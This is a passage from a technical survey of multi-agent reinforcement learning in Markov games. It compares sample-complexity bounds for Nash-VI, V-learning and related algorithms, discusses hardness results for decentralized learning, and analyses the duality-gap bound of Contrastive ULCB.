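The paper states its result as $H^4SAB/\varepsilon^2$ samples, which looks worse than Nash-VI by a factor of $H$. But it counts individual steps, and there are $H$ steps in an episode. Counted in episodes, the two results are the same:

| Method | Episodes for a gap of $\varepsilon$ | Memory | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| VI-ULCB | $H^4S^2AB/\varepsilon^2$ | $S^2ABH$ | One Markov pair, but the running time may not be polynomial |
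| OMNI-VI | $d^3H^4/\varepsilon^2$ | Polynomial in $d$, $H$, $K$ and the number of actions | One Markov pair |
| Nash Q-learning | $H^5SAB/\varepsilon^2$ | Grows in proportion to $K$ | Nested mixture that depends on history |
| Nash-VI | $H^3SAB/\varepsilon^2$ | $S^2ABH$ | One Markov pair |
| ME-Nash-QL | $H^3SAB/\varepsilon^2$ | $SABH$ | One Markov pair |
| Lower bound for any method | $H^3S(A+B)/\varepsilon^2$ | | |

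Of these methods, Nash-VI and ME-Nash-QL have the best dependence on $\varepsilon$, $H$ and the size of a tabular game, and ME-Nash-QL needs less memory by a factor of $S$. With 100 states, 10 actions per player and 10 steps, ME-Nash-QL stores 100,000 numbers instead of 10 million.

However, the table gives only the terms that dominate when $\varepsilon$ is very small. The full bound for Nash-VI also contains a term $H^3S^2AB/\varepsilon$, which is the larger one unless $\varepsilon$ is below about $1/S$. For ME-Nash-QL the extra term is $H^6SAB/\varepsilon$ in episodes, and it is the larger one unless $\varepsilon$ is below about $1/H^3$. In the example with 100 states, the bounds give roughly these numbers of episodes, leaving out constants and logarithms:

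| Target gap, with total rewards from 0 to 10 | Nash Q-learning | Nash-VI | ME-Nash-QL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10^9$ | $10^9$ | $10^{10}$ |
| 0.1 | $10^{11}$ | $10^{10}$ | $10^{11}$ |
| 0.001 | $10^{15}$ | $10^{13}$ | $2\cdot10^{13}$ |

At a gap of 1, which is 10% of the range, ME-Nash-QL, the newest algorithm, has the worst guarantee of the three. Its extra term is smaller than Nash-VI's only when $S$ is larger than $H^3$. The paper argues that this is common and gives Go, with $2^{361}$ states, as an example, but no computer could store a table for more than $10^{108}$ states. For a game small enough to fit in a table, Nash-VI is a reasonable first choice if there is room for the transition counts, and ME-Nash-QL is better suited to games with many states and short episodes.

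Neither of them reaches the lower bound when both players have many actions, since $AB$ is then much larger than $A+B$. V-learning, in which each player updates separately, depends on $A+B$ instead, but it needs more episodes when the horizon is long. Liu and colleagues show that an algorithm that explores without using the rewards cannot avoid the factor $AB$, because it needs at least order $H^2SAB/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. It can, however, reuse its data for many games that differ only in their rewards. Their own algorithm of this kind needs about $H^4SAB\log N/\varepsilon^2$ episodes to prepare for $N$ such games.

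## Learning when each player updates on its own

Nash Q-learning and Nash-VI keep an estimate for every pair of actions, so one program has to observe both players' choices and solve for a CCE at each state. In V-learning, each player instead keeps one value per state and learns only from its own actions and rewards, without solving a game. Bai and colleagues introduced V-learning for zero-sum games as Nash V-learning, in the same paper as Nash Q-learning.

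### One update of V-learning

A player that returns to the same state many times faces a bandit problem there. On each visit, it chooses one of $A$ actions and sees only that action's payoff. The payoffs drift because the opponent is learning and the estimates for later states change, so the player needs a rule with low regret against any sequence of payoffs. Nash V-learning uses a form of multiplicative weights for this.

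At the beginning, every value $\overline V_h(s)$ is $H$, every running loss $G_h(s,a)$ is 0, and the policy is uniform. At step $h$, in state $s$, the maximizer does the following:

1. Draw an action $a$ from $\pi_h(\cdot\mid s)$, and observe the reward $r$ and next state $s'$.
2. Add one to the number of visits to $s$ at this step, and call the new total $t$.
3. Replace $\overline V_h(s)$ with $(1-\alpha_t)\,\overline V_h(s)+\alpha_t\bigl(r+\overline V_{h+1}(s')+\beta_t\bigr)$, or with $H$ if that is smaller.
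4. Estimate the loss of the chosen action as $\bigl(H-r-\overline V_{h+1}(s')\bigr)/\bigl(\pi_h(a\mid s)+\eta_t\bigr)$, and the loss of every other action as 0.
5. Replace each $G_h(s,a')$ with $(1-\alpha_t)\,G_h(s,a')$ plus $\alpha_t$ times the new estimate for $a'$.
6. Make $\pi_h(a'\mid s)$ proportional to $\exp\bigl(-(\eta_t/\alpha_t)\,G_h(s,a')\bigr)$.

The learning rate $\alpha_t=(H+1)/(H+t)$ is the same as in Nash Q-learning. The step size is $\eta_t=\sqrt{\ln A/(At)}$ and the bonus is $\beta_t=c\sqrt{H^4AL/t}$, where $L$ is again a logarithmic factor. The minimizer runs the same steps but uses a lower value estimate and subtracts its bonus from it.

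Step 4 assigns zero loss to the actions the player didn't choose on that visit, and compensates by dividing the chosen action's loss by the probability of choosing it. If the player chooses an action a quarter of the time, the action's estimated loss is zero on about three visits out of four and about four times too large on the other, so the average is about right. Adding $\eta_t$ to the probability makes the estimates slightly too low, but stops them from becoming huge when the player picks a very unlikely action.

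Single updates are very noisy. Suppose the maximizer of the two-step game reaches X for the first time, plays action 1 and earns 0. The step size is 0.59, so the estimated loss is $2/(0.5+0.59)=1.84$, and the probability of action 1 falls from 0.5 to 0.25. If the maximizer had earned 1, the probability would still have fallen, to 0.37, because the method measures losses from $H=2$ and has no data yet showing that 1 is the best possible result at X.

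### Turning the record into an equilibrium

As in Nash Q-learning, the final policies have no guarantee, and the output is a mixture of past policies. In the general-sum version from *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games* (Song, Mei and Bai, 2022), the players execute the mixture much like the certified policies of Nash Q-learning, switching to a random earlier training episode at each state. But they choose among all earlier visits to the state, whatever actions they took there, and use a shared random seed for every choice. Each player then draws its action independently from the policy it had at the chosen visit.

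The seed makes all players use the same past visit, which is the only source of correlation. Suppose both players earn 1 for matching at X, and in four earlier visits they almost certainly played (1,1), (2,2), (1,1) and (2,2). With $H=2$, the weights on these visits are 0.05, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.50. With a shared seed, the players choose (1,1) with probability 0.35 and (2,2) with probability 0.65, so they nearly always match. If each player picked a past visit separately, they would match with probability $0.35^2+0.65^2\approx0.55$.

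The proof that this is an approximate CCE resembles the one for certified policies, with the bandit rule in place of the CCE inequality. Apart from the cap at $H$, a player's value after $t$ visits to a state is a weighted average of what it received plus its bonuses:

$$\overline V_h(s)=\sum_{i=1}^t w_i\Bigl(r_i+\overline V_{h+1}^{(i)}(s_i')+\beta_i\Bigr).$$

The bandit rule guarantees that, on those visits, no fixed action would have outperformed the actions played by more than the bonuses. So $\overline V_h(s)$ is at least what the best fixed action would have earned against the same weighted mixture of the other player's past policies. By the same backward induction as before, $\overline V_h(s)$ is at least what a deviating player could earn from $s$. This holds even if the deviator learns which visit the seed picked right after the step, because the next step has a new draw. Once the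 bonuses are small, following the mixture earns nearly $\overline V_1(s_1)$, so a player gains little by deviating.

In a zero-sum game, the players don't need the shared seed. Bai and colleagues let each player make its own draws, which gives two separate policies. The upper value bounds how much any opponent can win against the minimizer's mixture, and the lower value bounds how far any opponent can reduce the payoff of the maximizer's mixture. Both players recorded the same rewards and states and use the same weights, so subtracting the lower value from the upper cancels the rewards and leaves only the bonuses. Unlike the certified policies of Nash Q-learning, these two policies don't require a player to look up its opponent's actions.

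The players still have to store their policies from all of training. They don't need to communicate while they learn, and Foster and colleagues note that V-learning needs shared random bits only for the output.

### When separate learning needs fewer episodes

Suppose the players have visited a state $N$ times and tried every pair of actions equally often. Nash Q-learning then has $N/(AB)$ observations of each pair, and its bonus is proportional to $\sqrt{H^3ABL/N}$. In V-learning, the maximizer learns about its own $A$ actions from every visit, whatever the minimizer did. The maximizer's bonus is proportional to $\sqrt{H^4AL/N}$, and the minimizer's to $\sqrt{H^4BL/N}$. The number of episodes needed grows with the square of the bonus, so V-learning replaces the factor $AB$ with $A+B$ but adds a factor of $H$.

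Nash Q-learning needs about $H^5SAB/\varepsilon^2$ episodes for a duality gap of $\varepsilon$, and Nash V-learning needs about $H^6S(A+B)/\varepsilon^2$. V-learning has the smaller bound when $AB/(A+B)$ is larger than $H$, which means more than $2H$ actions each if both players have the same number of actions.

Later work reduced the cost. Song and colleagues need $H^5S\max(A,B)/\varepsilon^2$ episodes to learn an $\varepsilon$-CCE, and *V-Learning* has the same bound. They removed a factor of $H$ by using a different choice of step sizes and bonuses. Mao and Başar, in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized General-Sum Markov Games*, need $H^6S\max(A,B)/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 states, 10 steps and $\varepsilon=0.1$, and without constants and logarithms, the bounds are:

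| Method | Bound on episodes | 10 actions each | 100 actions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash Q-learning | $H^5SAB/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^{11}$ | $10^{13}$ |
| Nash V-learning | $H^6S(A+B)/\varepsilon^2$ | $2\cdot10^{11}$ | $2\cdot10^{12}$ |
| V-learning, Mao and Başar | $H^6S\max(A,B)/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^{11}$ | $10^{12}$ |
| V-learning with the better step sizes | $H^5S\max(A,B)/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^{10}$ | $10^{11}$ |
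| Nash-VI, including its extra term | $H^3SAB/\varepsilon^2+H^3S^2AB/\varepsilon$ | $10^{10}$ | $10^{12}$ |

The third and fourth rows have a slightly easier target, because limiting each player's gain to $\varepsilon$ allows a duality gap of $2\varepsilon$ in a zero-sum game. A fair comparison would multiply their bounds by four. After that adjustment, Nash-VI is the better choice with 10 actions per player, and it also returns a single pair of Markov policies. With 100 actions each, V-learning needs fewer episodes, and its advantage is much greater with many players. Ten players with 10 actions each have $10^{10}$ joint actions, too many for a method that keeps an estimate for each one, but V-learning's bound still contains only the factor 10.

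A simulator that can start from any state makes exploration unnecessary. Li, Chi and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model*, use one to learn an $\varepsilon$-CCE from about $H^4S(A+B)/\varepsilon^2$ simulated steps. Since an episode has $H$ steps, this is equivalent to $H^3S(A+B)/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, the order of the lower bound in the previous section.

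All these methods keep a separate bandit learner at every state, so they don't work when there are too many states to visit repeatedly. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extends V-learning to large state spaces by giving each player features of the state and its own action, whereas OMNI-VI uses features of both players' actions. The extended algorithm collects new data by replaying policies from earlier in training, and it returns a Markov CCE. The number of episodes it needs is polynomial in the number of features and grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, but each player's values must be linear in its own features, whatever the other player does.

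### Learning from a total

In some games, a player can't see what each opponent did but can observe more than its own reward. In an aggregative Markov game, the immediate reward depends on the player's own action and a total across the other players, such as their combined electricity demand. Two papers from 2026 use this total in a version of V-learning that divides the visits to each state into stages. Within a stage, the bandit learner updates the policy after every visit, but the value estimate changes only at the end of the stage. The learner then restarts from a uniform policy, and the next stage is longer.

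Huang, Mu and Chen (2026), in *Decentralized MARL for Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in Aggregative Markov Games*, use the total only to set the length of the next stage. If the total fluctuated a lot, the next stage is longer, so the players collect more data before they update the values. With two players, the guarantee is $H^5S\max(A,B)/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, the same as for general games.

They tested the algorithm on a game with two fishermen, two steps and two states, a high and a low fish stock. Each fisherman chooses an effort of 3 or 5. If both choose 3, the stock is certain to be high at the next step. If both choose 5, a high stock stays high with probability 1/5, and a low stock stays low. The learned policies earned each player about 19.2 to 19.5 per episode, more than two independent Q-learners earned. But the test did not measure how much a player could gain by deviating.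 Fishermen who both choose low effort may earn a lot even when either could earn more by fishing harder, so the test isn't evidence that the algorithm found a CCE.

Mu, Chen and Jia (2026), in *Exploiting Aggregate Feedback for Decentralized Equilibrium Learning in Markov Games*, make more use of the total. Each player knows its own reward function, so once it sees the total, it can calculate the immediate reward that each of its actions would have earned. It averages these rewards over the current stage to predict the next ones. The total doesn't show which state another action would have led to, so the player still has to learn the later rewards by trying actions. This method has a smaller proven error bound within each stage, but the bound on the number of episodes keeps the same order.

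Their experiment simulates ten households with solar panels over five periods. In each period, a household chooses to use 2, 3 or 4 kWh. The price rises with total demand, and the households share a 12 kWh battery, so what they do now affects later prices. There are 39 possible states per period and 59,049 joint actions. Each method trained for 20,000 episodes with each of five random seeds. The researchers then calculated the most that any household could gain by switching to a best response:

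| Method | Largest gain, policies at the end of training | Reward per household, yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate feedback | 0.332 | 12.87 |
| Stage-based V-learning | 0.364 | 12.85 |
| The same with adaptive stage lengths | 0.358 | 12.87 |
| New algorithm without aggregate feedback | 0.372 | 12.77 |
| Independent deep Q-learning | 0.812 | 14.63 |

Using the total reduced the largest gain by about 11% compared with the same algorithm without it. Adaptive stage lengths made a difference of only 0.006, less than the variation between seeds. Deep Q-learning earned the most reward but had by far the strongest incentive to deviate, so reward is a poor measure of equilibrium here too.

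A gain of 0.1 is worth 1 yuan, so a gain of 0.332 is about 3.3 yuan, or a quarter of what a household earns, and these policies are still far from an equilibrium. The mixture with the shared seed, which is the policy the theorem covers, did much better, with a largest gain of 0.138. The bound would have suggested about 19 million episodes for that accuracy, roughly a thousand times as many as the experiment used. However, Mu and colleagues report the mixture's largest gain only for their own algorithm, so the experiment doesn't show whether the total improves the final output or only the policies along the way.

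### Faster convergence with exact values

The previous results rely on sampled rewards. Suppose instead that after each round, every player learns exactly how well each of its actions would do, at every state, against the others' current policies. Ordinary multiplicative weights then has an error of order $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ rounds. In self-play the players can do better, because everyone's policy changes slowly and so the last round's payoffs predict the next round's well. "Optimistic" methods count the last round's payoffs twice, the second time as a prediction of the next round's.

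Mao and colleagues used this idea to reach a CCE at a rate of $(\log T)^5/T$ in general-sum Markov games. *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (Yorulmaz and Basar, 2025) improved the rate to $\log T/T$. Its algorithm reduces a player's step size when that player has done much better than any fixed action would have. The output is again a mixture of past rounds, and the players use a shared draw at each step.

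With $N$ players and $A$ actions each, their bound on the most that a player can gain by deviating is

$$\frac{864\,H^{7/2}N\,\bigl(\tilde\alpha\ln T+2\ln A+2\bigr)}{T},\qquad\tilde\alpha=70(\ln A)^2+2\ln A+2.$$

For two players with 10 actions each and 10 steps, this bound falls to 0.1 after about $6\cdot10^{11}$ rounds. The older result applies only after about $10^{13}$ rounds, because of a constant near $10^8$. Solving the steps one after another with ordinary multiplicative weights, as in backward induction, reaches the same tolerance in at most 1.15 million rounds per step. In this example, the $\log T/T$ bound is the smallest only for tolerances below about $10^{-6}$.

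The algorithm may converge much faster in practice than the constants suggest. Yorulmaz and Basar ran it on nine random games with two players, two states, two actions and two steps, and the gap shrank at about the predicted rate. In these games, the state stays the same with probability 0.8 whatever the players do, so the test omits the main difficulty of Markov games, that actions affect future states.

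These rates can't be compared directly with the episode counts in the tables above, because $T$ here counts rounds in which the players update every state with exact values. Estimating those values from play would take many episodes.

### Opponents with a memory

V-learning's guarantees apply to self-play. An efficient algorithm is unlikely to let an independent learner find a best response to whatever opponent it meets, because Bai and colleagues showed that this is at least as hard as learning parity with noise.

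A simple opponent shows the difficulty. For 200 steps it chooses between actions 1 and 2 by tossing a coin. At step 201 it counts how often it played action 2 at certain secret steps, then plays action 1 if the count is even and action 2 if it is odd, except that one time in ten it does the opposite. The learner earns 1 if it matches this last action. A learner that knew the secret steps could match it 90% of the time, but there are $2^{200}$ possible sets of steps, and a learner with even one step wrong matches it only half the time.

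Each episode gives one linear equation in the secret steps, but the noise makes a tenth of the equations wrong, and the learner doesn't know which. The known algorithms for this problem take time close to exponential in the number of steps. Without the noise, a few hundred episodes would be enough to solve for the secret steps.

Restricting the opponent to Markov policies would not remove the hardness. The opponent can toss all the coins before the episode and commit to a list of 201 actions, which is a Markov policy. It draws a new list for each episode, so the learner can infer the secret only from the pattern across episodes. The hardness therefore also applies to regret over whole episodes, even if the opponent plays a Markov policy in each one and never reacts to the learner.

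This rules out a natural way to solve zero-sum games, giving each player an efficient algorithm with low regret against every opponent and averaging their policies. V-learning avoids the problem because it has low regret only at each state, measured against its own estimates of future reward. If the parity game is zero-sum, its value is 1/2. V-learning's output is guaranteed to earn about 1/2 against this opponent, but not the 0.9 that a best response would earn.

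### Can the players do without the seed?

In a single-round game, the record of low-regret play is itself an approximate CCE. Foster and colleagues proved that players in general-sum Markov games can't always get an approximate CCE from V-learning by picking one training episode and following its policies to the end, unless every problem in PPAD has a polynomial-time algorithm.

Their result applies to far more than V-learning. They showed that no polynomial-time algorithm can produce a sequence of independent Markov policies with low regret for both players, even if the algorithm controls both players and knows the game. Regret here includes deviations that depend on the history of play. They proved a similar result for history-dependent policies in three-player games. Erez and colleagues had earlier found an algorithm that achieves low regret when only Markov deviations count.

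The proof is easiest to understand when the players repeat one hard single-round game at every step. Suppose they choose one of $K$ training episodes at random and follow its policies throughout. A deviating player can watch the other's actions and gradually work out which episode was chosen. A good forecasting method has a total error of only about $\ln K$, regardless of the number of steps. With a million training episodes, $\ln K$ is about 14, so in a game with thousands of steps the deviator can predict the other player's probabilities at almost every step and respond to them. If the deviator still gains almost nothing, the players must already have been close to a Nash equilibrium of the single-round game at some step. An efficient algorithm with low regret would therefore also find approximate Nash equilibria, which is PPAD-hard.

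This argument doesn't apply to V-learning's output because the seed produces a new draw at every step. The deviator can work out the previous draw, but that isn't enough to predict the next one. The hardness result doesn't apply to zero-sum games, since a linear program finds a Nash equilibrium of the single-round game.

Foster and colleagues also showed that if the game is unknown, any algorithm of this kind needs a number of episodes exponential in the number of players. This second result doesn't depend on any unproven assumption, but it doesn't seriously limit learning in two-player games, where an algorithm can estimate the whole game first.

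Independent players can have low regret if they accept a very long training time. Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, give an algorithm for general-sum games in which players never share random numbers. After each episode, every player sees the exact values of its own actions. The algorithm is an optimistic method with a different step size for each step of the game:

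$$\eta_h=\eta_0\,T^{-\alpha_h},\qquad\alpha_h=\frac{3(H-h)+1}{3H+1}.$$

In a two-step game with $10^7$ episodes and $\eta_0=1$, the step size is 0.0001 at the first step and 0.1 at the second. The first-step policies determine how often the players reach each later state. If these policies change slowly, the later learners face a nearly constant problem and have time to adapt.

After $T$ episodes, the record is a CCE to within a constant times $T^{-3/(3H+1)}$, even against deviations that use the history. For $H=1$ the rate is $T^{-3/4}$, which is better than that of ordinary multiplicative weights. For $H=2$ it is $T^{-3/7}$. For $H=10$ it is $T^{-3/31}$, so halving the error takes about 1,300 times as many episodes. Even in the small two-step example, with $\eta_0=0.1$, the bound guarantees a tolerance of 0.1 only after about 160 million episodes. The number of episodes needed for a given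 tolerance is exponential in $H$, which is consistent with the hardness result.

Yorulmaz and colleagues also give a version for players who see only their own states, actions and costs. Each player keeps its policy fixed for a block of episodes, estimates its values from that block, and then updates the policy. It requires that the players reach every state with some minimum probability as long as they all keep exploring.

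Players can cut off a discounted game after a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$. The total number of episodes is then quasi-polynomial, roughly $1/\varepsilon$ raised to a power proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. For large $1/\varepsilon$, this is much less than exponential but still impractical. With a discount factor of 0.9 and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the players have to consider 51 steps, and the bound for two players with two actions each is more than $10^{400}$ episodes.

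There is probably no polynomial-time algorithm that always finds an accurate CCE of a discounted general-sum game as a mixture of polynomially many independent policies. Yorulmaz and colleagues show this under ETH for PPAD. Players who share a seed don't need their CCE to have this form. If the same game has 100 states and they cut it off after 51 steps, the V-learning bound is about $3\cdot10^{13}$ episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

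## Bounding the gap between learned policies and the value of the game

OMNI-VI, the algorithm for large games described earlier, requires features to be supplied. Qiu and colleagues' Contrastive ULCB (for upper and lower confidence bounds) learns them from play. Its guarantee accounts for every source of error in the method. The features and transition probabilities are estimated from limited data, the solver returns only an approximate CCE, and each player then uses only their own marginal of that CCE.

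### The low-rank assumption

The algorithm assumes that the transition probabilities have the form

$$P_h(s'\mid s,a,b)=\phi_h^\star(s,a,b)^\top\psi_h^\star(s'),$$

where $\phi_h^\star$ and $\psi_h^\star$ each return $d$ numbers. OMNI-VI relies on the same form, but here the learner knows neither map. It does know the rewards, which lie between −1 and 1. The state space can be infinite, but each player has finitely many actions.

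Each transition can be thought of as one of $d$ kinds of event. The state and the two actions determine how likely each kind is, and the kind determines where play goes next. The first step of the small game has two kinds, a match, which leads to X, and a mismatch, which leads to the state where every reward is zero. So $\phi_1^\star$ is $(1,0)$ for the action pairs (1,1) and (2,2), and $(0,1)$ for the other two. The learner has to discover this grouping of the action pairs.

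The theorem also requires that $\phi_h^\star$ has length at most 1, that $\psi_h^\star$ has length at most $\sqrt d$, and that the state space has volume at most 1. Together these conditions keep the density of every next state at or below $\sqrt d$. With 20 features, the next state must therefore be spread over at least 22% of the state space. The theorem doesn't cover a game with continuous states in which the actions fix the next state exactly. (The small game meets the condition only if we set $d=4$. Its two possible next states each take up half the volume, so a certain transition has density 2.)

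### Learning features from real and sampled states

To learn the features, the algorithm trains a classifier to recognise real transitions. For each recorded $(s,a,b)$ it tosses a fair coin. On heads it keeps the real next state and gives the example the label $y=1$. On tails it substitutes a state drawn from a fixed distribution with density $q$, and the label is $y=0$. The classifier computes a score $f=\phi(s,a,b)^\top\psi(s')$ and predicts that the transition is real with probability $f/(1+f)$. Training minimizes the average of

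$$y\log\left(1+\frac1f\right)+(1-y)\log(1+f),$$

which is the usual loss for a classifier that predicts probabilities. By Bayes' rule, the best possible score is

$$f^\star(s,a,b,s')=\frac{P_h(s'\mid s,a,b)}{q(s')}.$$

In the small game, suppose $q$ gives probability 1/2 to each of the two possible next states. The real next state after a match is always X. The best score for X is therefore $1/(1/2)=2$, and the classifier should assign probability 2/3 to X being real. The best score for the other state is 0, because it can appear after a match only as a substitute.

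Multiplying the learned score by $q(s')$ gives an estimate of the transition probabilities. These estimates might not add up to 1, so the algorithm rescales them to get $\widehat P_h$.

After $k$ rounds, with high probability, the squared distance between $\widehat P_h$ and $P_h$, averaged over the data, is at most

$$\frac{32\,d\,L}{q_{\min}^2\,k},\qquad L=\log\frac{2kH|\mathcal F|}{\delta}.$$

Here the distance is the sum of absolute differences over all next states, $q_{\min}$ is the smallest value of $q$, and $\delta$ sets the chance of failure. The set $\mathcal F$ of functions that the classifier can represent must be finite and contain $f^\star$. Every state must be a possible substitute, because otherwise $q_{\min}$ would be zero.

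This kind of accuracy carries over to any value function. If the values lie between $-M$ and $M$, the error in the predicted next value is at most $M$ times the distance. Contrastive ULCB doesn't fit its transitions to the values, so jumps in the CCE cause no problems, and it doesn't need the rounding that OMNI-VI does.

### One round of the algorithm

Round $k$ has six parts:

1. Collect data. For each step $h$, start a new episode and follow the previous round's joint policy up to step $h$. Then choose both players' actions uniformly at random at steps $h$ and $h+1$, and record the two transitions.
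2. Fit the features at every step by training the classifier on all the data so far, and compute $\widehat P_h$.
3. Set the bonus
$$\beta_h=\min\left\{\gamma_k\sqrt{\widehat\phi_h^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\widehat\phi_h},\;2H\right\},\qquad\Lambda_h=\lambda_kI+\sum_{\text{past data}}\widehat\phi_h\widehat\phi_h^\top.$$
4. Working backwards from the last step, form the two estimates
$$\overline Q_h=r_h+\widehat P_h\overline V_{h+1}+\beta_h,\qquad\underline Q_h=r_h+\widehat P_h\underline V_{h+1}-\beta_h,$$
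where $\widehat P_hV$ is the average of $V$ over the predicted next states.
5. Find an $\iota_k$-CCE $\sigma_h$ of the two matrices at each state, and let $\overline V_h$ and $\underline V_h$ be their averages under $\sigma_h$.
6. Take the marginals $\pi^k$ and $\nu^k$.

Qiu and colleagues call a round an episode, but each step in a round requires a separate run, because the random actions make play depart from the joint policy. A round therefore uses $H$ episodes as defined in the earlier sections.

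Anyone implementing the method should also check how the matrix $\Lambda_h$ is computed, because the published pseudocode divides its sum by $k$ and the proof does not. With the division, the matrix hardly grows, so the bonus doesn't shrink as data come in.

The theorem covers how much data is needed, but not how much computing time. It assumes that training finds the best classifier in $\mathcal F$, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network. Computing $\widehat P_h\overline V_{h+1}$ also requires a CCE at every possible next state. In a large game, this average would have to be approximated from a sample of states, and the theorem doesn't include the extra error.

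### The five parts of the duality gap

Fix a round and drop the index $k$. The algorithm has in effect built two artificial games. Both use the estimated transitions $\widehat P$, but the optimistic game pays $r+\beta$ and the pessimistic game pays $r-\beta$. Write $\overline U^{\pi,\nu}$ and $\underline U^{\pi,\nu}$ for the values of a pair of policies in these games, starting from $s_1$. Let $\pi'$ be a best response to $\nu$ in the true game, and $\nu'$ a best response to $\pi$. The duality gap is $V_1^{\pi',\nu}-V_1^{\pi,\nu'}$. Adding and subtracting four quantities gives

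$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{Gap}(\pi,\nu)=\;&\underbrace{V_1^{\pi',\nu}-\overline U^{\pi',\nu}}_{\text{model error, maximizer}}+\underbrace{\overline U^{\pi',\nu}-\overline V_1}_{\text{CCE error, maximizer}}+\underbrace{\overline V_1-\underline V_1}_{\text{width}}\\
&+\underbrace{\underline V_1-\underline U^{\pi,\nu'}}_{\text{CCE error, minimizer}}+\underbrace{\underline U^{\pi,\nu'}-V_1^{\pi,\nu'}}_{\text{model error, minimizer}}
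\end{aligned}$$

with every value taken at $s_1$. This is an identity, so nothing is lost yet. Each part compares two quantities that differ in only one respect, which makes it possible to bound them separately.

**Model error.** The same two policies play in the true game and in the optimistic game. The optimistic game pays a bonus at each step but predicts the next state imperfectly, so

$$V_1^{\pi',\nu}-\overline U^{\pi',\nu}=\mathbb E\left[\sum_{h=1}^H\Bigl(-\beta_h+(P_h-\widehat P_h)V_{h+1}^{\pi',\nu}\Bigr)\right],$$

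where the expectation is over play in the optimistic game. If the bonuses outweigh the prediction errors, this part is negative and does no harm.

The bonuses outweigh nearly all of them. In the estimated game, the state at step $h$ depends on the previous step only through the features $\widehat\phi_{h-1}$. The proof uses this to show that the bonus at step $h-1$ covers the expected prediction error at step $h$. It needs data with two random actions in a row: the first lets play reach the states that a deviating player might reach, and the second tests the actions there. No bonus comes before step 1, so the error at that step is left over. It is at most

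$$\frac H{q_{\min}}\sqrt{\frac{32\,dAB\,L}{k}}.$$

The factor $AB$ appears because a deviation can lead to the same pair of actions every time, while the random data include that pair on average only once in $AB$ tries. (The published proof drops the factor $H$ at this point, which doesn't change the order of the final bound.) The same bound holds for the minimizer. More data make the classifier more accurate, so both model errors shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt k$, up to a logarithmic factor.

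The **CCE error** is the maximizer's gain in the optimistic game from switching from the joint policy to $\pi'$. Since $\sigma$ is an $\iota_k$-CCE at every state, this gain is at most $H\iota_k$, by the backward argument for known games. The minimizer also gains at most $H\iota_k$ in the pessimistic game. This error can be reduced only by running the solver to a smaller tolerance, not by collecting more data.

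**Width.** The algorithm can compute $\overline V_1-\underline V_1$ directly. To see why it shrinks, expand it along the path that the joint policy takes in the true game:

$$\overline V_1-\underline V_1=\mathbb E_\sigma\left[\sum_{h=1}^H\Bigl(2\beta_h+(\widehat P_h-P_h)(\overline V_{h+1}-\underline V_{h+1})\Bigr)\right].$$

As in the earlier algorithms, a wide interval means the next round will collect data where the learner is uncertain. With $d$ separate kinds of event, a term that falls like $1/\sqrt N$ after $N$ observations adds up to at most about $2\sqrt{dK}$ over $K$ rounds. Its average per round is therefore at most about $2\sqrt{d/K}$, which is 0.009 for $d = 20$ features and a million rounds, before multiplying by the constants.

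This counting argument needs fixed features, but the learned features change every round. The proof therefore uses the true features, which the algorithm does not have access to. In the true game, the state at step $h$ depends on the previous step only through $\phi_{h-1}^\star$, so one can bound the expected bonus at step $h$ in terms of how well past data cover $\phi_{h-1}^\star$.

### How accurate the solver must be

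The two CCE errors add up to at most $2H\iota_k$ in round $k$. Suppose the solver uses $\iota_k=1/\sqrt k$. Since

$$\sum_{k=1}^K\frac1{\sqrt k}\le1+\int_1^K\frac{dx}{\sqrt x}=2\sqrt K-1,$$

the average contribution over $K$ rounds is below

$$\frac{2H}K\cdot2\sqrt K=\frac{4H}{\sqrt K}.$$

With $H=10$ and $K=1{,}000{,}000$, this is 0.04, or 0.2% of the range of total rewards, which runs from −10 to 10. A fixed tolerance of 0.01 would contribute up to 0.2 no matter how long the algorithm ran.

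In the last of the million rounds, the tolerance is 0.001. This is easy for a linear program with 10 actions per player. Multiplicative weights would struggle, because the algorithm doesn't cap its estimates. Each step can add a bonus of $2H$, so the upper payoffs can range from −10 to 210, and the formula for the number of rounds of repeated play gives

$$\frac{220^2\cdot\ln10}{2\cdot0.001^2}\approx5.6\cdot10^{10}$$

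for a single state.

### The theorem

Theorem 4.2 of Qiu and colleagues combines the five parts. It sets $\lambda_k=c_0\,d\log(H|\mathcal F|k/\delta)$ for a large enough constant $c_0$, lets $\iota_k$ shrink at least as fast as $1/\sqrt k$, and uses

$$\gamma_k=\frac{4H\bigl(12\sqrt{ABd}+\sqrt{c_0}\,d\bigr)}{q_{\min}}\sqrt{\log\frac{2Hk|\mathcal F|}\delta}.$$

Then, with probability at least $1-3\delta$,

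$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\mathrm{Gap}(\pi^k,\nu^k)\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(H|\mathcal F|K/\delta)\,\log(c_0'K)}K},$$

where $\lesssim$ hides a constant factor, $c_0'$ is another constant, and

$$C=\frac{H^4d^4AB+H^4d^3A^2B^2+H^6d^2AB}{q_{\min}^2}+H^6d^3.$$

The number of states doesn't appear in the bound. Halving the average gap takes about four times as many rounds. The term with $A^2B^2$ is larger than the first term whenever $AB$ exceeds $d$. It comes from random exploration, which adds a factor of $\sqrt{AB}$ twice. The bonus needs one to cover prediction errors, and bounding the average bonus along the joint policy's path adds the other. The two terms with $H^6$ come from the uncapped estimates, which can reach about $3H^2$ even though true values never exceed $H$.

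The bound also depends on the choice of substitute states. If the state space has volume 1, the uniform density has $q_{\min}=1$, the largest possible value. A distribution whose smallest density is 0.1 makes the first three terms 100 times larger than the uniform density does.

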